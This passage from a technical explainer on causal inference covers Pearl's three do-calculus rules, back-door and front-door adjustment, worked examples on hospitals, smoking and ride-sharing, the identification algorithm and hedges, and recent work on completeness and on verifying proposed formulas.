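To do so, they must also assume faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independencies except those the graph implies. Model B at the start of this section violates this assumption. X affects Y there, but the hidden coins exactly mask the effect, so an algorithm that assumes faithfulness would infer no connection between X and Y. Fienberg, Glymour and Spirtes defended the assumption by arguing that, for common families of models, exact cancellation has probability zero if the parameters are chosen at random. In a finite sample, however, a near-cancellation can look the same as an exact one. Selection or design can also make cancellation likely, as when a thermostat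 keeps a room at a constant temperature and so removes the correlation between the heating and the temperature.

Boeken and Mooij show that several existing algorithms can be applied to their continuous-time systems, as long as the analyst can reliably test whether whole paths are independent. If researchers record such a system only at intervals, some of its independencies may be missing from the data, and they may then infer the wrong graph.

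## The three rules and how to use them

Given a causal graph, an analyst can use the do-calculus to turn a question about an intervention into one about observational data. Each of its three rules permits one kind of change to an expression such as P(y | do(x)), provided the graph passes a d-separation test. The analyst applies the rules until no *do* remains, and can then estimate the result from observational data. Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, proved that the three rules are enough to derive every effect that the graph and the data determine.

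The rules below use the notation of Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012). X, Y, Z and W are non-overlapping sets of variables. X is what has already been set by intervention, Y is the outcome, Z is what the rule adds, drops or exchanges, and W is anything else that has been observed. X and W may be empty. The expression (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) means that X and W together d-separate Y from Z.

Each test uses an altered copy of the graph G. A bar over a variable means its incoming arrows are removed, and a bar under it means its outgoing arrows are removed. So G_X̅ is the graph without the arrows into X, and G_X̅Z̲ also lacks the arrows out of Z.

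### Rule 1: adding or dropping an observation

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) in G_X̅

In words, after someone sets X, learning Z gives us no more information about Y if we already know W. The rule holds because deleting the equation for X leaves a smaller structural causal model with graph G_X̅ and disturbances that are still independent. D-separation implies independence in that model as in any other.

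The hospital example shows why the arrows into X must be removed. Suppose a fifth of the doctors treat everyone, a fifth treat nobody, and the rest treat only severe cases. Together they treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, as before. Among treated patients, 67.5% recover if their doctor treats everyone, and 50% recover if their doctor treats only severe cases. The doctor's habit therefore helps predict recovery, although it affects recovery only through treatment. Habit and severity both point into treatment, so conditioning on treatment opens the path between them. If the ministry orders treatment for everyone, both arrows disappear and the habit no longer helps predict recovery, so Rule 1 allows us to drop it.

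We cannot use the rule to drop severity, because the arrow from severity to recovery remains after the intervention. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.675 for all patients but 0.50 for severe ones.

### Rule 2: exchanging an action for an observation

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) in G_X̅Z̲

Deleting the arrows out of Z removes every route by which Z could affect Y. Any paths left between them are back-door paths, which begin with an arrow into Z. If X and W block all of these, the association between Z and Y in the full graph comes only from Z's effect on Y, so observing Z = z gives the same answer as setting Z to z.

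Pearl proves Rule 2 by adding a variable F with an arrow into Z. When F is idle, Z follows its usual mechanism, and otherwise F fixes Z at z. *Introduction to Judea Pearl's Do-Calculus* (Tucci, 2013) compares F to a switch. Rule 2 then means that, among cases where Z equals z, the position of the switch makes no difference to Y. Conditioning on Z blocks any path from the switch to Y that leaves Z along an outgoing arrow. If the path instead meets an incoming arrow at Z, then Z is a collider and conditioning opens it, but the path has to continue along a back-door path, which X and W block.

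The condition fails for treatment and recovery when nobody records severity, because the back-door path through severity is open, but it holds among patients of equal severity.

### Rule 3: adding or dropping an action

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) in G_X̅Z̅(W)

Here Z(W) is the set of nodes in Z that are not ancestors of any node in W in G_X̅. Only these nodes in Z lose their incoming arrows. When W is empty, every node in Z loses them.

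With no W, the rule is close to the common-sense idea that an action makes no difference to Y if it cannot affect Y. For example, shutting the ice cream shops does not change the crime rate. The condition fails for treatment and recovery because there is an arrow between them.

The reason for the exception for ancestors of W is harder to see. Suppose half the days in winter are cold, and a pond freezes on exactly those days. A building's heating comes on during 90% of cold days and 10% of mild ones, and the radiators are warm exactly when it is on. Given a warm radiator, the chance that the pond is frozen is 0.9. If a caretaker turns the heating on regardless of the weather, a warm radiator is no evidence about the weather, and the chance is 0.5. So P(frozen | do(heating on), warm radiator) differs from P(frozen | warm radiator), even though the heating has no effect on the pond.

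If we removed the arrow from weather to heating before testing, no path would connect heating and pond, and the rule would wrongly allow us to drop the action. But the arrow stays because heating is an ancestor of the radiator's warmth, which we have observed. This leaves the path from heating through weather to pond open, so the test fails, as it should. The online guide *do-calculus* gives an example with two Z variables, where one causes W and only the other loses its incoming arrows.

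When a rule's condition fails, some distribution compatible with the graph violates the rule's equality, as Fienberg, Glymour and Spirtes pointed out in their comment on Pearl's paper. The two sides might still be equal in a particular case, but the analyst can't justify the step from the graph alone.

### The back-door formula

The most common use of the rules is to justify adjusting for measured variables. A set Z satisfies the back-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if

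1. no member of Z is a descendant of X, and
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

To derive the formula, start by splitting the effect over the values of Z, which the ordinary laws of probability allow:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(y | x, z). The rule applies because only back-door paths from X remain in G_X̲, and Z blocks them by the second condition.

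Rule 3 turns the second factor into P(z). In G_X̅, every path from X starts with an outgoing arrow. No member of Z is a descendant of X, so a path from X to Z must at some point run into an arrow coming the other way. That point is a collider, and it blocks the path because this factor conditions on nothing. The result is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

*An Overview of The Back-Door and Front-Door Criteria* (Javidian and Valtorta, 2018) derives the same formula using the switch variable. The first condition makes the switch independent of Z, and the second makes it independent of Y given X and Z.

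This is the ministry's calculation again, but Z no longer has to consist of the direct causes of X. In an example from *The Effects of Interventions*, socioeconomic status affects both a patient's weight and the decision to take a drug, and weight affects recovery. Nobody recorded status. Weight does not influence who takes the drug, but it lies on the only back-door path,

drug ← status → weight → recovery

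so adjusting for weight is enough. If a study had recorded both variables, adjusting for either would have to give the same answer, since both calculations estimate the same effect. An analyst who gets clearly different answers from a large sample can reject the graph.

### Adjusting for the wrong variables

It is tempting to adjust for everything in the data set, but some variables make the estimate worse. Suppose doctors assign a treatment by tossing a coin, and it relieves pain without affecting recovery. Half of the patients are robust, and only robust patients recover. Of the patients who are neither treated nor robust, 80% are in pain afterwards, compared with 20% of everyone else. The recovery rates are then

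| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| In pain | 50% | 20% |
| Free of pain | 50% | 80% |
| All patients | 50% | 50% |

The bottom row gives the right answer. Overall, 35% of patients are in pain, so adjusting for pain gives a recovery rate of 0.50 with treatment and 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.59 without it. A harmless treatment then seems to lower the recovery rate by nine points. Pain is a collider, with arrows coming in from both treatment and robustness. An untreated patient who is pain-free is probably robust, while a treated one may be pain-free because of the treatment. The derivation above fails at Rule 3 because the treatment changes how many patients are in pain.

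Colliders can also come before the treatment. *The Effects of Interventions* has a graph in which Z affects both X and Y and is affected by two other variables, E and A. E also affects X, and A also affects Y. Leaving Z out keeps the path X ← Z → Y open. Adjusting for Z alone closes that path but opens X ← E → Z ← A → Y, so this time the derivation fails at Rule 2. The analyst has to adjust for Z together with E or A. It can therefore be necessary to adjust for a collider, and a variable isn't always safe to adjust for just because it was measured before treatment.

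Adjusting for a variable on the causal path hides part of the effect. Suppose Z in the hospital table is a complication that the treatment can cause, and nothing affects both treatment and recovery. Then the unadjusted rates are correct, and the treatment is harmful. Adjusting for the complication would make the treatment look beneficial, because the formula uses a complication rate of 50% with or without treatment, when treatment raises the rate from 20% to 80%. Rule 3 again does not apply, since P(z | do(x)) is not P(z).

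In the textbook's example of this mistake, researchers adjust for blood pressure measured at the end of a drug study, even though the drug works partly by changing blood pressure. The same adjustment would be correct in a different graph, where blood pressure leads people to seek treatment.

### The front-door formula

Statisticians had long warned against adjusting for anything that the treatment affects. Pearl found an exception for cases where a common cause of X and Y is missing from the data. The analyst can then still estimate the effect of X on Y by using a variable on the causal path between them and adjusting in two stages.

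The example is the dispute over smoking (X) and lung cancer (Y), with a hidden gene U that may affect both. Suppose researchers can measure the tar (Z) in people's lungs. Tar satisfies the front-door criterion if

1. every directed path from smoking to cancer goes through tar,
2. no back-door path connects smoking to tar, and
3. smoking blocks every back-door path from tar to cancer.

The graph has the arrows X → Z, Z → Y, U → X and U → Y. The second and third conditions are stricter than necessary, since other measured variables can sometimes block the paths these conditions forbid. Pearl derives the formula in three tasks.

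**Task 1: the effect of smoking on tar.**

P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x) (Rule 2)

Without the arrows out of X, the only path from smoking to tar is X ← U → Y ← Z. Cancer (Y) is a collider on this path and blocks it.

**Task 2: the effect of tar on cancer.** Rule 2 does not apply directly, because the back-door path Z ← X ← U → Y is open. Smoking lies on that path, so the first step is to bring it in:

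P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x P(y | do(z), x) P(x | do(z)) (laws of probability)

= Σ_x P(y | z, x) P(x | do(z)) (Rule 2)

= Σ_x P(y | z, x) P(x) (Rule 3)

Rule 2 now applies because conditioning on smoking blocks the back-door path. Rule 3 applies because smoking comes before tar, so changing the amount of tar in people's lungs would not change who smokes. Task 2 is a back-door adjustment for smoking.

**Task 3: the effect of smoking on cancer.**

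P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)) (laws of probability)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | x) (Task 1)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), do(z)) P(z | x) (Rule 2)

= Σ_z P(y | do(z)) P(z | x) (Rule 3)

= Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′) (Task 2)

The third line adds a do because no rule can remove do(x) from P(y | do(x), z) directly. Rule 2 fails because of the path through the gene. Rule 3 also fails, even though tar blocks the route from smoking to cancer. Smoking is an ancestor of tar, which the expression conditions on, so the arrow from gene to smoking stays and the test fails, as it did for the heating and the pond.

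We can avoid this problem by replacing the observation of tar with an intervention on it. In G_X̅Z̲ the only arrows left are X → Z and U → Y, so no path connects tar and cancer, and Rule 2 applies. Once we set tar by intervention, smoking can no longer influence cancer, so we can remove do(x) by Rule 3. In the last line, x is the value we set for smoking, and x′ ranges over all the values of smoking in the population.

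### Smoking, tar and cancer in numbers

Suppose half the population smokes, and 90% of smokers but only 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. The cancer rates are

| | No tar | Tar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 10% | 30% |
| Smokers | 40% | 60% |

The observed cancer rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 among smokers and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.12 among non-smokers, a gap of 46 percentage points.

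For the front-door formula, first find the effect of tar by averaging over smokers and non-smokers according to their shares of the population:

P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45

P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25

Then weight these by how often smoking and not smoking lead to tar:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.43

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.27

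In this example, smoking raises the risk of cancer by 16 percentage points, about a third of the observed gap. Smoking raises the probability of tar by 80 points, and tar raises the risk of cancer by 20 points for smokers and non-smokers alike, so multiplying 0.8 by 0.2 also gives 0.16.

We can check this result with a model that includes the gene. Suppose everyone with the gene smokes and nobody else does, so the two rows of the table give the cancer rates of people with and without the gene. If everyone had to smoke, 90% of both groups would have tar. The cancer rate would be 0.58 among people with the gene and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28 among the rest, which averages to 0.43, the same number the formula gives without any data on the gene.

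It can do so only because, in the graph, the gene accounts for the rest of the gap. At equal levels of tar, smokers have a cancer rate 30 points higher than non-smokers. An analyst who believed smoking also damages the lungs directly and there is no hidden gene would include those 30 points in the effect and conclude from the same table that smoking adds 46 points. The formula also requires some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with it, or one of the four cells would be empty.

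*The Effects of Interventions* has a deliberately unrealistic table in which the front-door formula reverses the raw comparison between smokers and non-smokers. Of 400,000 smokers, 15% have cancer, compared with 90.25% of 400,000 non-smokers. Tar is present in 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers. Tar raises the cancer rate from 10% to 15% among smokers and from 90% to 95% among non-smokers. The formula gives a cancer rate of 54.75% if everyone smoked and 50.25% if nobody did, so smoking is harmful if the graph is right.

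### The answer to the fumigation problem

The same steps solve the eelworm problem in Pearl's paper. With Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ again standing for the eelworm counts before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season, the effect of fumigation (X) on yield (Y) is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z₁ Σ_z₂ Σ_z₃ P(y | x, z₂, z₃) P(z₂ | x, z₁) Σ_x′ P(z₃ | z₁, z₂, x′) P(z₁, x′)

The derivation uses all three rules. Rule 1 drops Z₁ from the factor for yield, because the later counts and the fumigation already account for its influence. Rule 2 then replaces do(x) with x in that factor and in the factor for Z₂. The count at the end of the season requires the front-door manoeuvre, since last year's eelworms affect both the farmers' choice and, through the birds, the final count. Rule 2 turns the observation of Z₂ into an action, and Rule 3 drops do(x). This leaves an adjustment for the farmers' choice and the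 count before treatment, which is the sum over x′. Few people would guess this formula from the graph, and it would be easy to write x in place of x′ by mistake.

### Front-door conditions in practice

In their comment on the 1995 paper, David Cox and Nanny Wermuth doubted that the front-door formula would often be useful, because situations where one could assume its conditions with any confidence "seem likely to be exceptional". Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin said they would remain "somewhat sceptical" of the whole approach until they saw convincing applications.

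The smoking example may not meet the front-door conditions. Breum, Rytgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional*, note that smoking might cause cancer by routes other than tar, and that whatever influences both smoking and cancer might also influence tar. They suggest flu vaccination as a better candidate. People who get vaccinated differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, but those differences may have little to do with how the body responds to the vaccine. If measurements of that response captured everything the vaccine does to prevent infection, they could serve as the mediator, as tar does in the smoking example.

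Thirty years after Pearl's paper, Breum and colleagues still describe applications to real data as limited. Their examples include a 2023 study of mobile stroke units, ambulances that can treat a stroke on the spot, by Piccininni and colleagues. Nobody had recorded how crews decided whether to wait for a unit, so the researchers used the time until patients received clot-dissolving treatment as the variable on the causal path. In a 2022 study, Inoue and colleagues looked at whether chronic pain raises the risk of death through opioid prescriptions.

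Chronic pain is unlikely to affect mortality only through opioids, but the formula can still be meaningful when a direct effect exists. Fulcher and colleagues showed in 2020 that, under a different set of assumptions, it measures the part of the effect that passes through the intermediate variable. Breum and colleagues also describe this result. That quantity is useful, but it isn't the total effect, which was the original question.

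Some recent work uses the formula mainly to try out new statistical methods. *Toward a Semiparametric Efficiency Theory under Equality Constraints in Nested Markov Models* (2026) applies it to smoking and coronary heart disease in data from the Framingham study. The estimated effects are small and negative, which suggests that smokers have a slightly shorter time before either heart disease appears or the record ends. Because the outcome combines those two events, the result is weak evidence about the disease.

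Researchers can also test the conditions to some extent. In *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model*, Guo, Benkeser and Nabi (2023) developed tests based on Verma constraints, which are independencies that may appear only after the data are reweighted, much as they are in the truncated factorisation. The researchers applied their methods to data from education and emergency medicine.

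*The Paper of How* (Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler, 2024) gives the best answer so far to Cox and Wermuth. It studies Uber and Lyft passengers who agree to share a ride with a stranger for a lower fare. Many drivers believe that sharing leads to lower tips, and passengers who agree to share do tip less. But people who want a cheaper ride may tip less anyway, and the data don't record passengers' generosity.

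A passenger who agrees to share gets a shared ride only if an algorithm finds someone else going the same way at the time. The decision to share is X, an actual shared ride is Z, and the tip is Y. Bellemare and colleagues compared rides with the same origin and destination in the same two-hour period, and adjusted for the full fare. They argue that, among such rides, whether a willing passenger gets a match is unrelated to generosity. They estimated how agreeing to share changes the chance of a shared ride, and how a shared ride changes the tip among passengers who made the same choice, then multiplied the two estimates. They found that almost all of the difference in tips came from the kind of passenger who agrees to share.

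Nobody shares a ride without having agreed to, so one of the four combinations of X and Z never occurs, and the estimate applies only to passengers who agreed to share. The most doubtful condition is that the decision affects the tip only through actual sharing. For example, a passenger who agreed to share but rode alone might tip more out of relief. Still, this case is more believable than the smoking one, because the researchers know roughly how the algorithm assigns shared rides and why a passenger's character should not affect the assignment.

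Glynn and Kashin's earlier application to job training had no such advantage. Some people who sign up for a programme never enrol, and whatever keeps them away may also affect their earnings. According to Bellemare and colleagues, Glynn and Kashin acknowledged that the conditions did not hold, although their estimates came close to those from an experiment. Bellemare and colleagues expect the method to work best where people make a choice and something unrelated to them determines whether it takes effect. They mention a proposal to study how a criminal record affects employment by using background checks that miss real records or report false ones.

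## Deciding whether the data can answer the question

An analyst who tries the three rules and finds no derivation may have missed one. For any causal graph without cycles, an algorithm can either find a derivation or prove that none exists.

### What identifiable means

An effect P(y | do(x)) is identifiable in a graph if any two models with that graph and the same distribution of the measured variables also give the same P(y | do(x)). Huang and Valtorta compare only models that give every combination of measured values a positive probability. The definition treats the distribution as known exactly, so identifiability does not depend on sample size.

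Finding two models that fit the same data but give different effects proves that the effect is not identifiable. In the simplest case, a treatment X has an arrow to recovery Y, and X and Y share an unmeasured common cause. Suppose the hospital never recorded severity, so it knows only that half the patients were treated and that 57% of treated and 70% of untreated patients recovered.

In one model, severity works as in the original example, and the treatment raises the recovery rate by 12.5 points. In the other model, the hidden cause has no influence on recovery, which the graph permits. The recovery rate would then be the observed 57% if everyone were treated and the observed 70% if nobody were, so the treatment lowers it by 13 points. Both models generate the same records, so no calculation on those records can determine the effect.

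### The identification algorithm

*When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) traces the general algorithm to Jin Tian. The algorithm works with quantities written Q[S], each the joint distribution of the variables in S under an intervention that sets every other measured variable. If S contains all the measured variables, Q[S] is the observed distribution. The algorithm starts from that distribution and tries to derive the Q needed to answer the question.

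1. **Find the target.** Delete X from the graph. Let D be Y together with every variable that still influences Y. Then P(y | do(x)) is Q[D], summed over the members of D other than Y.
2. **Split.** Put two variables in the same group if a chain of two-headed arcs connects them. These groups are called c-components, short for confounded components. Do this for the whole graph and again for D alone.
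3. **Factorise.** List the variables with causes before effects, and write the observed distribution as a product of P(variable | all earlier variables). Multiplying the factors that belong to one c-component gives its Q.
4. **Marginalise.** Each c-component S of D lies inside some c-component T of the whole graph. Sum out every variable in T that has no directed path to S within T.
5. **Recurse.** Removing variables may have broken the chains of arcs. If so, split again, keep the piece that contains S, and return to step 4.
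6. **Stop.** The algorithm succeeds if it reaches S alone for every c-component of D. It fails if, for some S, other variables remain but it can neither sum any out nor split the group.

In Shpitser's version, each step only removes edges from the graph, which never rules out a later step. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to backtrack and runs quickly even on large graphs.

### A graph where adjustment fails

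Suppose a clinic gives patients a symptom questionnaire and uses the score (W) to decide, partly at random, whom to invite for treatment (Z). The invitation affects who gets treated (X), and treatment affects recovery (Y). Conscientious patients report more symptoms and are more likely to accept treatment. Frail patients have more symptoms and are less likely to recover. Nobody measured conscientiousness or frailty, so the graph is

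W → Z → X → Y, with arcs W ↔ X and W ↔ Y

No back-door adjustment works here. With no adjustment, the path X ← Z ← W ↔ Y is open. Adjusting for the score blocks that path but opens X ↔ W ↔ Y, because the score is a collider on it. Adjusting for the invitation alone also opens this second path, because the invitation is an effect of the score.

The algorithm still finds an answer. Once someone sets the treatment, no other measured variable influences recovery, so the target is Q[Y]. The c-components of the whole graph are {W, X, Y} and {Z}. Taking the variables in the order W, Z, X, Y, the observed distribution is

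P(w) P(z | w) P(x | w, z) P(y | w, z, x)

The second factor is Q[Z], and the other three multiply to give

Q[W, X, Y] = P(w) P(x, y | w, z)

Within {W, X, Y}, the score has no directed path to recovery, because its only route runs through the invitation. Summing it out leaves

Q[X, Y] = Σ_w P(w) P(x, y | w, z)

Without the score, no chain of arcs connects treatment and recovery, so they are now separate c-components. Dividing by Q[X] gives Q[Y], which is the effect:

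P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w) P(x, y | w, z) / Σ_w P(w) P(x | w, z)

In effect, the sums calculate what would happen if the clinic made the same invitation decision z for everyone, whatever their score. Under that policy, treatment and recovery would have no common cause, so ordinary conditioning would be enough to find the effect of treatment on recovery.

Suppose the clinic's records for invited patients are

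| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 25% | 75% |
| Treated, among the invited | 20% | 60% |
| Treated and recovered, among the invited | 18% | 34% |

The formula gives

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = (0.25 × 0.18 + 0.75 × 0.34) / (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.60) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

These figures come from a model in which half the patients are conscientious and half, independently, are frail. Patients have a high score if they are conscientious, frail or both. Among invited patients, 80% of the conscientious and 20% of the others accept treatment. With treatment, 30% of frail patients and 90% of the others recover, so treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.60. The formula gave the same result without any data on either trait. Averaging the recovery rates of treated, invited patients over the two score groups would give 0.65.

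The left side of the formula does not contain z, so if the graph is correct, the records of uninvited patients must lead to the same 0.60. The clinic can test the graph by checking whether they do.

### Hedges

Now suppose the invitation letter includes dietary advice that helps patients recover, which adds an arrow Z → Y. The clinic wants to know what would happen if it treated everyone but kept sending letters as before. The score and the letter now influence recovery even when the clinic sets the treatment, so D is {W, Z, Y}, with c-components {Z} and {W, Y}.

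The algorithm has to compute Q[W, Y] from Q[W, X, Y]. It can't sum out the treatment X, because X affects recovery, and it can't split Q[W, X, Y] into smaller factors, because the chain X ↔ W ↔ Y connects all three variables. The algorithm therefore stops, and the effect is not identifiable.

The sets {W, Y} and {W, X, Y} form a hedge. In general, a hedge is a smaller set of variables inside a larger one, with these properties:

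- Chains of arcs connect all the variables within each set.
- The larger set contains a variable that the intervention sets, and the smaller one doesn't.
- Both sets have the same endpoints, which lie in the smaller set. Every variable is an endpoint or has a directed path to one within its set.
- The endpoints include Y or influence it along paths that avoid the intervention.

The smallest hedge occurs in the graph with an arrow from X to Y and a bidirected arc between them. Its two sets are {Y} and {X, Y}.

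*Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012; first presented in 2006) describes how to build, from any hedge, two models in which the intervention has different effects. In both models, each hidden cause is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the first, each variable is 1 if an odd number of its causes equal 1. The second is the same, except that variables in the smaller of the hedge's two sets do not depend on anything outside that set.

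Two models can share the graph with an arrow from X to Y and an arc between them, yet differ in the effect of X on Y. In both, X copies a hidden coin flip. In the first model, Y is 1 if X differs from the coin and 0 otherwise. In the second, Y is always 0. Without intervention, X always matches the coin, so both models produce identical records. But setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 half the time in the first model and never in the second.

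The paper also contains a mistake, though it doesn't affect the algorithm. Under its "hedge criterion", an effect is non-identifiable if there is a hedge for any subset of the variables being set. Shpitser later published a counterexample, and the clinic shows the same problem. If the clinic sends the letter to everyone and also treats everyone, D shrinks back to {Y} and the earlier formula gives the answer, with z fixed at "invited". The hedge for treatment alone is still in the graph, so the 2006 criterion would wrongly classify this policy's effect as non-identifiable. The corrected criterion requires a hedge for the whole intervention.

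### What the completeness proofs cover

Pearl conjectured in 1995 that the three rules were sufficient, and two teams independently proved it in 2006. Shpitser and Pearl's *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* proves that the algorithm finds a formula for every identifiable effect in graphs where each hidden variable is a common cause of measured ones. Huang and Valtorta's *Identifiability in Causal Bayesian Networks* proves this for graphs with hidden variables in any position.

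The rules, together with ordinary probability, can reproduce the algorithm's two main operations, which are splitting a Q into c-components and summing variables out. The rules therefore yield the same formula whenever the algorithm succeeds, and if it fails, there is a hedge and no formula exists. Huang and Valtorta also noticed that Rule 1 is redundant, because whenever it allows dropping an observation, Rule 2 allows turning the observation into an action and Rule 3 allows dropping the action.

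The proofs cover the effect of setting any group of measured variables on any other group, given a graph without cycles and the joint distribution of all measured variables. Shpitser and Pearl extended them to effects within a subgroup, P(y | do(x), z), which need separate treatment because they can be identifiable when the overall effect is not. Suppose a drug affects recovery only through blood pressure, and an unmeasured cause influences both drug use and blood pressure. The drug's overall effect on recovery is not identifiable. But among patients whose blood pressure after the drug is z, the recovery rate is P(y | z), whether or not an experimenter assigned the drug.

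The proofs assume nothing about the form of the equations. An analyst who assumes more can sometimes determine an effect even when the algorithm fails. If all the equations are linear, for instance, an instrumental variable such as random assignment can be enough.

### When the data come in pieces

Researchers often have several data sets, each covering different variables. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023), by Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash, proved that the do-calculus rules remain complete for one such case, where each data set describes some variables while experimenters set all the other measured ones. Earlier proofs for subgroup effects used models in which some combinations of values never occur, so they did not hold under the positivity assumption. The case of arbitrary data sets remained open. *Identification Methods With Arbitrary Interventional Distributions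 as Inputs* (2020) gave algorithms for it but proved them complete only for one class of inputs.

Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, show that the rules are not complete for arbitrary data sets. Their paper defines completeness without reference to any algorithm: whenever the available distributions determine an effect, some sequence of rules and ordinary probability steps must turn it into an expression in those distributions. By this definition the earlier results still hold. The counterexample is the graph

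W ← X ← U → Z → T

where U is hidden. One data set records X and Z, another records X and T, and a third records Z and W. Nobody has recorded W and T together, and the question is what P(w, t) is. The target involves no intervention at all.

Because W depends only on X, the unknown probabilities P(w | x) must satisfy

P(z, w) = Σ_x P(w | x) P(x, z), for every value z

and once we have them,

P(w, t) = Σ_x P(w | x) P(x, t)

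The first line is a set of linear equations, and it may have many solutions. Fortunately they all give the same answer. Take any solution b(x). Since T depends only on Z, P(x, t) equals Σ_z P(t | z) P(x, z), so

Σ_x b(x) P(x, t) = Σ_z P(t | z) Σ_x b(x) P(x, z) = Σ_z P(t | z) P(z, w)

The right-hand side does not contain b. P(w, t) is therefore determined, even though P(w | x) and P(t | z) may not be.

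To see why the rules can't produce it, let each variable be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Correlations then multiply along the path, as in Wright's path analysis. If the correlation is a between W and X, c between X and Z, and b between Z and T, the three data sets reveal c, cb and ca. The correlation between W and T is

acb = (ca)(cb) / c

With c = 0.2, cb = 0.1 and ca = 0.12, this is 0.06, and P(W = 1, T = 1) = (1 + 0.06)/4 = 0.265.

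If X and Z are independent, c is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. The answer is still determined, because W and T are then independent too and the probability is 0.25.

No cleverer formula avoids the problem. The rules and the laws of probability only ever add, subtract, multiply and divide, so any derivation would end in a ratio of two polynomials, N/D, in the known quantities. Write α for ca and β for cb. If N/D equals αβ/c whenever c is not zero, then

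αβD = cN

Two polynomials that agree over a whole region agree everywhere, so this also holds at c = 0, where it becomes αβD = 0. D must therefore be zero at c = 0 for all α and β, including α = β = 0. But the point α = β = c = 0 is a valid model, the one where X and Z are independent, and a derived formula would have to be defined there.

The result limits what the rules can derive more than what an analyst can calculate. A computer can solve the linear equations, and in the two-valued example an analyst could use the ratio and handle c = 0 separately. The more practical difficulty is that when X and Z are nearly independent, the ratio divides by a number close to zero, which greatly magnifies small sampling errors.

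### Checking a proposed formula

An analyst may already have a formula, perhaps from a colleague, a program or a study with a similar graph, and want to know whether it is correct. Running the identification algorithm doesn't settle this, because it returns one correct formula and there may be others. In *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions*, Freni, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) give an example in which a treatment affects an outcome only through M, and another variable, C, is also measured. If C is a common cause of treatment and outcome, the algorithm returns the back-door formula with C. If C is a common effect of both, the algorithm returns P(y | x). It never returns the front-door formula with M, which is also correct in both graphs.

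Searching for a derivation of the proposed formula works only if the formula is correct. Otherwise the search may never end, because a derivation can always be made longer, for example by repeatedly multiplying by Σ_c P(c | y, do(x)), which equals 1, and then removing it. Freni and colleagues do not know of a general method that always stops with the right answer, and suspect there may be none.

One proposed way to test a formula for a causal effect is to look for counterexamples. A program picks random coefficients for a linear model with normally distributed disturbances, calculates the true effect, and compares it with the formula's result. In one such model, where C is a common effect, setting the treatment to 1 gives an average outcome of 1, while adjusting for C gives −1/3. A single mismatch refutes the formula. A formula that is wrong for linear models could match only at special coefficients,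 such as an exact zero, which a random draw from a continuous range has no chance of hitting. Passing the test is weaker evidence, since a formula could hold in every linear model and fail in others.

The program has found correct formulas that the standard criteria miss. In one graph, two sets of variables fail the front-door criterion because an open back-door path connects them to the outcome. The front-door formula still passed the test for both sets, and Freni and colleagues then proved it correct without assuming linearity.

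*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang et al., 2026) uses derivation search to grade expressions written by language models. Benchmarks usually compare an answer with a reference text, so they mark P(f | do(a), do(b), do(c), d) wrong when the reference is P(f | do(b)), even if the graph makes the two equal. DoVerifier, the paper's program, searches for a sequence of rules that turns one into the other. It raised the share of answers counted as correct from 58% to 94% for the small model Mistral-7B, and from 57% to 73% for Llama3.1-8B. The search can end because it covers only single probabilities, and a graph has a finite number of them. DoVerifier therefore cannot handle the back-door and front-door formulas, which are sums of products.

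### What to do when the effect is not identifiable

More records of the same kind won't help, but a new measurement might. In *What Should We Measure Next?*, Väänänen, Cui and colleagues (2026) work out which single addition to a graph would make an effect identifiable. The addition is either the common causes behind one arc or the variables that carry the influence along one arrow. If both an arrow and an arc join X and Y, either addition works, because measuring the common causes allows a back-door adjustment and measuring the variables between X and Y allows the front-door formula.

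To learn the effect of treatment alone, the clinic with the dietary advice could measure any one of three things: conscientiousness, which would break the chain X ↔ W ↔ Y at one end; frailty, which would break it at the other; or whatever carries the treatment's effect to recovery. Finding out how the letter affects treatment would not help. Sometimes no single addition is enough. If X affects Y through two variables and shares a separate hidden cause with each, removing one source of confounding leaves the other.

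If no new measurement is possible, the data may still give bounds. In the example of the hospital without severity records, 285 of every 1,000 patients received treatment and recovered, and they would also recover if everyone were treated. Another 215 received treatment and did not recover. The records don't show how the 500 untreated patients would have responded to treatment, so the recovery rate under universal treatment lies between 0.285, if none of them would have recovered, and 0.785, if all would have. By the same reasoning, the recovery rate with no treatment lies between 0.35 and 0.85. The effect of treatment is therefore between −56.5 and +43.5 percentage points.

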